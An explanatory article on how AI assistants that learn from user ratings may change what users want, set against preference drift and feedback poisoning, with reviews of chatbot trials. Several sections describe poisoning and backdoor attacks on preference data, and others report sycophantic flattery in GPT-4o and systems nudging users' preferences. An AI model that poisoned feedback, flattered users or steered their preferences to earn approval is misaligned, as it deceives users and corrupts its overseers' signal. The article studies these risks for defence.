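# Preference change caused by the AI system that learns from it

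## What are induced preference change, drift and poisoning?

Induced preference change occurs when an AI system's behaviour toward people changes what they want. It matters most for systems that learn from their own users. A company that trains an assistant on users' ratings treats those ratings as evidence of what the users want. If months of using the assistant have changed what they want, their ratings are still honest but partly reflect the assistant's influence. Machine learning already has methods for handling drift, where people's wants change for reasons unrelated to the system, and poisoning, where some people deliberately submit false feedback. Researchers have not settled whether induced change is a separate problem, how to detect it, or whether a company should act on preferences it helped to create.

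### How a system learns from feedback

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the steps. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In one comparison from a public dataset called PRISM, the question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

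From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer to any question x a numerical score r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to be chosen. The developers then train the assistant's policy, the rule by which it produces answers, to earn high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, since a policy trained only to raise the score may exploit flaws in the reward model. The company deploys the result, users rate its answers, and the developers use the ratings in the next round of training.

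This loop includes a learner and a deployed system. The learner is the training process that uses people's feedback to estimate what they want and updates the system accordingly. The deployed system is the model people use, and any influence on them comes from it. The learner then fits its estimate to their feedback, and the fit does not depend on why they chose as they did.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, for which the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main signal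 keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode illustrates half of the loop, in which ratings can push an assistant toward reassurance. It is probably not a case of induced change, which would also require the reassurance to change the people who give the ratings. A few days is little time to acquire a new taste, and OpenAI reported no sign that anyone had.

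### One rise, three stories

Suppose a company runs an assistant that people consult about their health, jobs and quarrels. The assistant is reassuring from the start, because user ratings are only one of several influences on its training. Users regularly see two answers side by side, one reassuring and one frank, and pick the better one. In January they pick the reassuring answer 40% of the time. By December, after the company has retrained the assistant for a year, they pick it 58% of the time.

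Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reassuring answer that is preferred 40% of the time scores about 0.41 below the frank one, since ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.41. At 58%, it scores about 0.32 above. The reward model now ranks the reassuring answer higher, so the next version of the assistant will probably give more answers like it.

Perhaps the users would have changed even if the assistant had never existed. It was a year of layoffs and illness, and people under strain wanted comfort. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences shift with age, scarcity and even hunger.

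Or perhaps a group sent the company many false ratings from accounts that always chose the reassuring answer, while real users still prefer frankness by 60 to 40. To produce the whole rise, the false ratings would have to make up 30% of December's feedback, which is a lot but not absurd for a product with open sign-up.

The assistant may instead have caused the change in preferences. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind and defensible on its own, but over many sessions the person may find other explanations harder to consider. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. If it did happen widely, by the end of the year users would find frank answers harsh and would honestly say so.

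The ratings are the same in every version. More generally, as Li and colleagues point out, repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both, and exposure coming first does not show that it was the cause.

### Sorting the causes

Induced preference change is change in people's actual preferences caused by the deployed system, whether or not anyone intended it. Drift is change in their preferences that would have happened without the system. In both cases, the feedback still reflects people's preferences accurately. Poisoning is deliberately inserting or altering feedback so that it no longer reflects the preferences of the people it is attributed to, though the preferences themselves don't change.

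Much of the technical literature uses "drift" more broadly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of models that alter what they predict, applies "concept drift" to any change over time in the process that generates the data. Such changes can be exogenous, like an ageing population in a hospital's records, or endogenous, meaning that the model itself causes them. Induced change is therefore a kind of drift in this sense. Some learning methods don't distinguish between the two. The method in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) lets the reward vary with time and gives recent comparisons more weight, so it would follow the rise toward 58% whatever caused it.

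The causes fit into one sum:

change in reported preference = drift + induced change + corruption + sampling error

To see why the equation holds, let P₀ be the share of users who truly prefer reassurance in January and P₁ the share who do in December. Let N₁ be the share who would have preferred it in December had the system not acted. Drift is N₁ − P₀ and induced change is P₁ − N₁, so they add up to P₁ − P₀, the real change. Corruption is the change in how far false feedback moves the reported share. Sampling error is the rest of the observed change. The equation is true by construction, so it explains nothing by itself. The company observes one number, 18 points, and has four unknowns.

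Sampling error here includes changes in who uses the assistant, as well as chance. Users who like frank answers may leave, which raises the share who favour reassurance even though nobody has changed their mind. The assistant may itself have driven them away. Fybish and Susnjak describe a feedback loop of this type, in which decisions based on a model shrink some groups' share of the later training data, in extreme cases to nothing.

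The parts can also interact. If poisoners succeed, the next retraining produces a more reassuring assistant, which may then change honest users' preferences. The false ratings count as corruption, but the change in honest users counts as induced change because the deployed system caused it. Drift can also affect induced change if people come to like reassurance more readily in a bad year than they would in a good one. Since N₁ describes a world without the system, the sum assigns that joint effect entirely to induced change. This is a convention, and another way of splitting the total would assign some of the effect to drift.

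### Relative to what?

N₁ is the awkward quantity, because nobody ever observes it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build their definition of influence on it. Write θ for a person's state of mind, so far as it affects how they would evaluate the system's actions. Under a policy π, the states θ₀, θ₁ and so on, over H steps, follow some probability distribution. Under an inaction policy π₀, which always does nothing, they follow another. The policy π influences the person if the distributions differ:

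P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π₀)

The course a person's preferences would have taken under inaction is the natural path. (Carroll and colleagues say "natural reward evolution"; their full model also covers what a system should optimise when rewards change.)

This definition doesn't require intent. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a policy trained only to behave as randomly as possible, which still influences people if their evaluations end up different from what they would otherwise have been. Influence can also occur when preferences stay the same over time. If users would have gone from 40% to 30% on their own but the assistant held them at 40%, the induced change is ten percentage points. The definition covers welcome influence too, such as a good tutor's influence on students.

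Defining "doing nothing" is harder. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of work on limiting AI systems' side effects, distinguishes three baselines: the state of the world at the start, the world in which the agent never acted, and the world in which it stops acting from now on. Using January's 40% as the baseline would count all honest change as influence, including any change the layoffs caused. Switching the assistant off in December would give a baseline for the coming year, but that baseline would include the past year's influence. N₁ requires a world in which the assistant did not act during the year. Even then, if people were using the assistant before January, the 40% already includes some of its earlier influence.

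People in that world would still have questions, and they would take them to a friend, a doctor or a rival assistant. Research on social media has also had difficulty choosing a comparison, and Carroll and colleagues list those it has used: a chronological feed, another recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the random version. It defined "natural preference shifts" as those that would occur under a random recommender, and treated this as an approximation to having no recommender. That is workable for a feed but much less so for an assistant, since random answers to medical questions are unlike anything a person would otherwise have received. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, using minimal intervention in some cases and a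 human tutor in education.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. The assistant may have left users wanting less reassurance than if they had used a more flattering rival, but more than if they had used a frank version of the same assistant. A claim that it moved its users by some number of points therefore has no definite meaning without a stated comparison. The 2024 paper says that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommends extra caution about influence where defining it is especially hard.

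### Wanting, believing and answering

A rating can also change while the preference behind it stays the same. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish conative states, which concern how the world ought to be, from cognitive states, which concern how it is. A user who picks reassuring answers because she now thinks they are more often correct has changed a belief. If that is all that changed, she will go back to frank answers once she is shown that the reassuring ones are less accurate. A user who already knows this and wants the comfort anyway has changed a preference. The two kinds of change are not always easy to separate, since preferences often depend on beliefs. Kanwal and Tran, who model the two as separate variables, cite their earlier finding that students' educational preferences can depend on inaccurate folk theories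 and change once someone corrects those theories.

According to Carroll and colleagues, most existing reward learning does not separate preferences from beliefs, emotions and passing appetites, so θ in their definition stands for a whole cognitive state. Their term "influence" therefore covers more than induced preference change. For example, an assistant that only misinformed people would count as influencing them. They think a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two.

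Habit is another confounder. After a year, a user may pick the reassuring answer because it is familiar. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), on how people and chatbots adapt to each other, observes that routines generally need sustained use to form and often become visible only when something disrupts them. Franklin and colleagues' definition of preference would include habits, since it covers any process, conscious or automatic, that produces liking or disliking. A narrower definition that excludes mere habit seems more useful for interpreting ratings, because a habit that a person would drop without regret is weak evidence of what they want.

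The way people answer can also change. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which stated preferences vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them, so a company that replaced its side-by-side comparison with a thumbs-up button in June could see stated preferences jump because of the button. Users may also learn that ratings steer the assistant and start to exaggerate, much as a patient in one of Fybish and Susnjak's examples overstates his symptoms to qualify for follow-up care. The sum above has no term for these shifts, so unless the company keeps its question and its users' incentives fixed, it will count them in whichever term it estimates by subtraction.

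People give inconsistent answers even without any attempt to change their preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, repeating the same six pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Random changes like these cannot explain the assistant's numbers. If one answer in ten flips at random, a true 40% shows up as 42%, and no amount of random flipping carries it past 50%, so a result of 58% must have a systematic cause.

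### Panels and records

Verified panels and provenance records are often proposed as remedies for untrustworthy feedback. A verified panel is a small group of people whose identity and honest participation the company has checked, and whose answers serve as a trusted reference for the larger set of ratings. A provenance record lists who gave a piece of feedback, when and through what channel. It may include an exposure record, which lists the model versions a person used, how much they used them and for what. Checking identity and origin helps most directly against poisoning. But panel members who use the assistant can change along with everyone else, and even a flawless record of who gave a rating doesn't rule out that the assistant changed what that person wants.

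## Does induced change need a category of its own?

A separate category is worth having only if the existing remedies for drift and poisoning fail when a company applies them to induced change. To test this, suppose the assistant from the example above caused the whole rise in its users' preference for reassuring answers, from 40% in January to 58% in December.

### Following the latest preferences

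Companies often train on comparisons that they gathered over months or years. Ordinary training gives an old comparison as much weight as a new one, so if people have since changed their minds, their old answers pull the system towards things they no longer want. An early remedy was Non-Stationary DPO, the method in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the assistant's policy directly to people's choices and skips the separate reward model. The new method starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change with time t:

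P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

To fit the scores at the present time, T, training multiplies the weight of each comparison made at time t by γ^(T−t−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. With monthly steps and γ = 0.7, last month's comparisons count in full, those from the month before count 70%, and those from a year ago count about 2%. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary training.

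Old comparisons would be useless if preferences could change without limit, so the theory assumes a known bound B on the total change. If w_t stands for the parameters of the best policy at time t, the assumption is:

‖w₂ − w₁‖ + ‖w₃ − w₂‖ + … + ‖w_T − w_{T−1}‖ ≤ B

The change may be gradual or sudden. The bound B also sets the discount, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of parameters, so a company that expects more change should discount older comparisons more heavily. With n comparisons, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) and grows with √B.

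The researchers tested Non-Stationary DPO on public datasets with simulated drift. In one test, one automatic scorer labelled the earlier comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and affected most comparisons, the method predicted present preferences better than ordinary methods by as much as 20%. In another test, the researchers gradually shifted survey answers from American ones to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The method stayed above 60% accuracy, while ordinary training fell to around 55%. The researchers attribute drift to external factors such as social influence, and their experiments did not include an assistant that could change its users.

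Later work favors fast updating even more strongly. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers an agent serving someone whose preferences switch a limited number of times. An agent that never uses the feedback it receives after acting makes errors in proportion to the time it runs. If the feedback is unambiguous, an agent that updates at the first error after each switch makes errors that grow only with the number of switches. There is also some evidence from real people, as Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on earlier answers got worse over time for some participants in three of four settings.

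Discounting older comparisons makes the problem worse in the case of the reassuring assistant. Suppose the share of comparisons favoring the reassuring answer rises evenly over the year, and the company collects the same number of comparisons each month. Ordinary training fits the average, 49%, and still ranks the frank answer slightly ahead. With γ = 0.7 the weighted average is about 54%, and with γ = 0.5 it is about 56%, so the reassuring answer wins. The more heavily the company discounts older comparisons, the sooner it acts on its own assistant's influence. It also loses useful data. Comparisons from early in the year are outdated if a recession caused the change, but if the assistant caused it, they are the closest thing the company has to a record of what people wanted before the assistant influenced them.

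Induced change also creates a problem for the bound B. When the causes are external, one can reasonably treat the total change as a fact about the world that someone could estimate in advance. Under induced change, the total depends on which assistant the company deploys, and the company is using the bound to train that assistant.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personalised assistants could anchor users to their past values and slow the evolution of values across society. Users anchored this way would give ratings that stay the same over time, so a method that looks for change would find nothing to correct.

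### Removing false feedback

Research on poisoning usually assumes an attacker who can falsify a limited part of the data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses the standard form of this assumption, in which an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way. The remaining comparisons are honest, and the defender tries to learn roughly what they would have learned without the corruption.

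False comparisons can do a lot of damage even when they are a small fraction of the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favoured praise or criticism of a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. On one dataset, a reward model trained on clean data scored the praise above the answer people had originally chosen in about 31% of cases. With 2,000 false comparisons added (4.6% of the data), that rose to 95%. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how many false comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy.

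An attacker can also reverse some of a dataset's labels without changing its size. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) showed that for a simple class of policies, reversing a label shifts the training gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the policy) by a fixed amount. An attacker can therefore compute these shifts in advance and look for a few that add up to the desired change. In a test with 50 real comparisons, seven reversals moved the trained policy 0.224 away from the policy trained on clean data and left it about 0.012 from the attacker's target. The researchers had built that target from seven reversals, so the test shows that an attacker can find a working combination when one exists, but not that seven reversals can reach any target.

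The same researchers also worked on the defence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give each comparison an impact score, which is the size of the shift that reversing it would cause. The defender guesses an upper limit K on the number of false labels and drops the K comparisons with the highest scores, whichever answer won. However the attacker chooses the labels, the following bound then holds:

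error in the gradient ≤ error from dropping honest data + Kδ/(N − K)

Here N is the number of comparisons and δ is the highest score among those that remain. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker reversed more than K labels. In a deliberately severe test, an attack reversed the 30% of 160,000 labels with the highest impact. Ordinary DPO produced a policy 0.155 away from the clean-data policy, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and trimming reduced that distance to 0.018. The test favoured trimming, because the attack falsified the comparisons that trimming removes. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, trimming reduced the distance much less, from 0.130 to 0.118, and a penalty for moving far from the starting policy helped in both cases.

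If this defence is applied to December's ratings, with K set at 18% of them (the smallest share that could account for the rise), about 58% of the remaining comparisons will still favour reassurance. This is because the impact scores do not depend on which answer won, unless they happen to be higher for the users who changed. By the defence's own standard, 58% is the right answer, because its goal is the policy that clean data would produce and all of December's ratings are clean. A company could redefine "clean" to mean what its users would have said without the assistant, but it has no dataset of those answers to use as a target.

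A larger change would go undetected and also make filtering counterproductive. Suppose an assistant raised the share of its users who prefer reassurance from 20% to 80%, so that at least 60% of them changed their minds. A filter that removes unusual ratings would then remove those of people who still want frank answers, making the feedback look even more favourable to the assistant. A more sophisticated filter would not help if it used only the ratings, because enough false ratings could produce the same data.

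Some recent attacks make poisoning look more like ordinary feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one user with no special access could change a model for everyone. The user prompts the model until it happens to produce the desired output, such as an invented fact or false financial news, and then votes for it. Every step follows the product's rules. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack that redirects models that handle both images and text by imperceptibly changing the images in only 2% of the preference data. A person checking the labels might find nothing wrong. Inspecting accounts and labels may therefore miss poisoning too. But both attacks still involve someone who wants a particular result and tampers with a small part of the data, and induced change can happen without either.

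### The causes side by side

| | Drift | Poisoning | Induced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the change? | Events, ageing, other people | Someone who falsifies feedback | The deployed system |
| Are the reports honest? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What share of people is affected? | Any share, sometimes nearly everyone | Usually a small share of the feedback; nobody's preferences need change | Any share of users, possibly most |
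| Does the change follow the system's behaviour? | No | Only if the attacker adapts to the system | Yes |
| What does discounting old feedback do? | Follows the change, as intended | Gives recent false feedback extra weight | Follows the system's influence and discards the least influenced feedback |
| What does removing suspect feedback do? | May remove the first people to change | Limits the damage if the assumed cap holds | Keeps the changed majority and may remove people who have not changed |

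The fourth row matters most in practice because a company can change its own assistant, whereas it cannot stop a recession and can only make an attacker's work harder.

### Is it a kind of drift?

Some researchers would classify induced change as concept drift, in a broad sense of the term. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call changes in data "performative drift" when a deployed model causes them and "intrinsic drift" when they have other sources. They treat performative drift as a special case of concept drift.

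This is fair as a point about wording, but it doesn't follow that drift methods will work. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves note that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish performative drift from other drift, and that both can be present at once. They built a separate detector that identifies performative drift by deliberately varying the model's predictions. Induced change needs its own detector, and the usual remedy backfires on it, so it is a separate category for most practical purposes.

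A newer classification sorts drift by cause, though in a different sense. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, represent the process behind the data as a structural causal model, in which a function f computes each variable X from its direct causes and an outside input U:

X = f(direct causes of X, U)

In exogenous drift, the causal model's outside inputs change while its functions stay the same. Endogenous drift is a change in one of the functions, and it is called target drift if that function produces the outcome being predicted. Confounder drift is a change in something that causes both the outcome and one of its predictors. In structural drift, a causal link appears or disappears. "Endogenous" here means inside the causal model, but in Fybish and Susnjak's review it means that the deployed model caused the change, so a reader of both could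 easily confuse the two meanings.

Where induced change falls in this scheme depends on how someone draws the causal graph. Launching the assistant adds a new cause of people's preferences, which is structural drift, much like the scheme's example of a new tax that begins to affect demand. If the graph already includes the assistant, releasing a more reassuring version changes the value of an existing cause, which is closest to exogenous drift. If the graph leaves the assistant out, its effect looks like target drift, because people faced with the same answers now choose differently. A wave of layoffs could also fall into any of these classes. The scheme identifies which part of the process changed, but a company worried about its own influence needs to know who or what changed it.

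The paper does support the broader argument that the remedy should fit the cause. Barboza and colleagues argue that drifts with different causes can look alike in the data and still need different responses. In simulations, they paired a learner with a standard detector that triggers adaptation when errors rise. The detector helped after some endogenous changes, but when the relationships between variables were nonlinear, it gave no clear advantage and seemed to lower accuracy just after the change.

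Induced change also complicates what counts as success. Drift methods aim to match people's present preferences, and Non-Stationary DPO measures its shortfall against the reward at time T. Accuracy is a sensible goal when drift is external, because the system can reduce the shortfall only by fitting its users better. A system that can change people can also reduce it by making their preferences fit the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites work showing that recommender systems can gain an incentive to shift preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Research on performative prediction, where a model affects what it predicts, deals with this problem directly.

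### Is it a kind of attack?

Another view is that induced change belongs with attacks, because a system that changes people and then collects their approval is manipulating them. This is most plausible when the company knows its system has this effect. Fybish and Susnjak discuss "performative power", a measure of how much a firm can affect people's behaviour, and note that firms with a lot of it can steer populations towards more profitable outcomes. Attacks and system-caused change also both involve a feedback loop. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) observes that attackers adapt to detectors, which then adapt to the attackers, so the detector helps to shape the data it will later receive.

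Defences against poisoning assume that the attacker and the defender are separate parties. In Yang and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses which labels to reverse, and the defender knows only the resulting data and the maximum number of reversals. With induced change, the company that runs the defence also runs the assistant that causes the change. It can examine and alter what the assistant does, so it doesn't have to guess how many labels an opponent might reverse. The change can also happen without anyone intending it.

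Deleting an honest rating because the assistant influenced it disregards a person who said what they wanted, whereas deleting a false rating silences nobody, since no real person holds the preference it reports. Influence on preferences is also not always wrong. Kanwal and Tran point to schools that try to develop fairness and self-control, and to public health programmes that treat preferences about smoking as legitimate targets for change. Some induced change is surely manipulation, but identifying it requires a test of how the change came about, because neither the honesty of the ratings nor the number of people who changed is enough to tell whether they were manipulated.

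The case for a separate category is therefore practical. Induced change resembles drift in that people report their preferences honestly, and it resembles poisoning in that their feedback may mislead the learner. Neither the remedy for drift nor the remedy for poisoning deals with that combination.

### When an attacker starts it

The categories describe causes, and one cause can lead to another. Many poisoning attacks change a model in order to influence people. The targets in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments included companies and controversial causes, because a real attacker might want to advertise a product or sway public opinion. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies attackers with ideological motives, who plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that it promotes a biased account of some topic.

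Suppose that in March an attacker supplies 3% of an assistant's feedback, all of it favouring answers that praise a certain diet. The company retrains the assistant, which starts to recommend the diet, and by September many users have come to like the diet and rate such answers highly. The company discovers the attack and deletes every false rating. It is right to delete them, but the users' own ratings remain, and those are honest. If the company retrains on the cleaned data, the assistant may go on recommending the diet. Restoring the February version would stop the assistant's influence but would not reverse the change in users' preferences.

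How often this happens is unknown. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often the poisoned model produced the text the attacker wanted, not whether readers would change their minds. At least one line of formal work already keeps the two parts separate. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the deployed policy shapes the process that generates the data, and an attacker then corrupts a fraction of that data.

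An attacker may be able to change users' preferences without tampering with their feedback. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) describes a compromised chatbot that presents an attacker's opinion as objective evidence when users ask about a related subject, and behaves normally otherwise. If the chatbot persuaded its users, the result would be induced change with a malicious origin. It would not be poisoning in the sense used here, because the users' ratings would be real, and a company that searched for fake ratings would find none.

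The distinction between poisoning and induced change can also blur when a user is sincere. The lone user in Hillel and colleagues' study votes for falsehoods on purpose. An enthusiast who believed the same claims could cast the same votes and have the same effect on the model. Those votes would not count as poisoning because they would be honest. But if the model then persuaded other users of the enthusiast's view, the change in those users would still be induced change.

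## How much do AI systems change what people want?

The reassuring assistant's 18-point effect on its users was an assumption. To measure real effects, researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to different kinds of conversation, and asked them what they want. A month of daily use can shift the answers by about ten percentage points, at least on whether people would take a personal problem to an AI system. The new answers may not reflect new preferences, because people also learn what a chatbot can do by using it. Few studies have checked whether the effects last.

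### Five minutes of conversation

The fastest change on record comes from two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant, a stranger. Regardless of their choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other and told them which it was. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and received the same instructions to be supportive as the human listeners. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

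Most of this gap of almost 25 points seems to come from talking to a stranger, not from AI raising demand for itself. Judging by the group sizes, 68% of the 529 people in the AI group had chosen AI before the conversation, and that share rose by only two or three points. Of the 415 people in the human group, 62% had chosen AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. Preferences drift negligibly over five minutes, so the first choice is a reasonable stand-in for the natural path. The comparison is rough, since the first question was about the experience at hand and the second about a future one.

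The assignment was not perfectly random either. Anyone still waiting for a human partner after three minutes went to the AI group, and Shi and colleagues later excluded more people from the human group, mainly because of technical trouble or too few messages. This may be why the groups started about six points apart. The researchers report that including everyone who had a conversation did not substantially change the results.

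The conversations changed people's beliefs as well as their choices. Participants who talked to the AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. Those of them who had originally wanted a human came to rate it as highly as people who had wanted the AI had rated it at the start. Participants who talked to a stranger found strangers 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who expects a mechanical reply and gets a warm one has good reason to choose differently next time, even if what they want has not changed.

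### A month of daily use

Shi and colleagues also ran a longer trial with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick more than one option. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

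Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so these totals could include changes that would have happened without it. The causal evidence comes from the differences between the groups.

| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Change, in points | Change in share choosing a human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | −5.4 |
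| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Drift should affect all three groups about equally, so subtracting one group's change from another's removes it:

effect of personal over non-personal topics = 11.6 − (−1.2) = 12.8 points

The same subtraction gives 10.7 points for open-ended conversation, which is closest to ordinary use. Both figures compare one way of using ChatGPT with another, so if a month of non-personal conversation also changed people's preferences, the subtraction removes that effect along with the drift.

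A bigger worry is that the groups started so far apart, at 31.6% and 20.2%. If each had about 330 people, random assignment would rarely produce so wide a gap. Dropout may have contributed. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed tasks or hardly used the chatbot. If people who disliked confiding in ChatGPT tended to leave the personal group, those who stayed would have been keener on it from the start. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. But this adjustment cannot correct for any difference in how easily the remaining people would change their minds.

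Learning could explain this result too. About half of the participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but using it for recipes or spreadsheets teaches people little about how it responds to grief. Only people who talked to it about personal matters would learn that, which could explain why the non-personal group showed no change. The study also relied on a survey answer and did not record whom participants turned to when they next had a problem.

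Shi and colleagues looked for features of the conversations that correlated with the change. People who received more messages validating their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end, and the odds roughly doubled for each standard deviation of extra validation. This is only a correlation, since someone who is coming to like ChatGPT will probably tell it more of their troubles, giving it more feelings to validate.

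### Liking less, wanting more

If people were only learning how good a chatbot is, their desire for it should rise or fall with their enjoyment of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked both in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which describes two trials with 3,534 UK adults. They varied how strongly a model, Llama 3.1 70B, sought a relationship with its user, for instance by joking, professing emotions or taking a personal interest. They did this by adding a multiple of a trained vector v to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text:

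steered activations = original activations + λv

The multiplier λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the model warmer than usual, and negative values made it colder and more formal. (Graded doses like these can help detect influence.) In the larger trial, 2,028 people enrolled to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a value of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

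After the first session, users rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen for the warmer models and risen for the colder ones. Helpfulness ratings barely differed at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

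Desire, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that that week's conversations had ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warmer models, and it rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warmer models. At the end of the month, users of the warmer models were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, adjusted for their answers at the start. This effect was largest at λ = 0.5 and smaller for the warmest model. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale, so ordinary products were already fairly close to the level with the largest effect.

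The direction of the change therefore depends on what users are asked. A company would see a warm model's appeal fade if it asked users how engaging the model was, but would see demand grow if it asked about future companionship.

This is the best evidence in any of the chatbot trials that a system can change a preference itself. Learning doesn't easily explain why people would want more of something they enjoy less, especially as participants also felt less understood by the model over the weeks. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may have been a reaction to the ending. The warmer models also made people about 5 points more likely to believe that AI is conscious, and someone who thinks they are leaving a conscious being might feel sad for that reason.

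Only about 23% of participants showed the pattern of rising sadness and falling enjoyment, while 45% showed increases in both. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person developed the first pattern for every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one.

The study included one test of behaviour, in which participants at the end of the month could either say goodbye to the model, which took extra time for no extra pay, or finish immediately. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. Since the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the long or the short trial, the difference could partly reflect who joined each. Within the month-long trial, the warmer models as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, because many users of the coldest model also said goodbye.

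### Flattering and personalised assistants

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reports the trial closest to the story of the reassuring assistant. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user would often be considering something unwise. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They were more inclined to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

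Participants rated their own chatbot each week, so the two groups were rating different products. A person whose preferences never changed could still rate an agreeable chatbot above a neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, as it would if people had quickly formed an opinion of their chatbot. Data from the group without a chatbot can't show whether changed preferences caused the difference, because that group completed only the first and last surveys.

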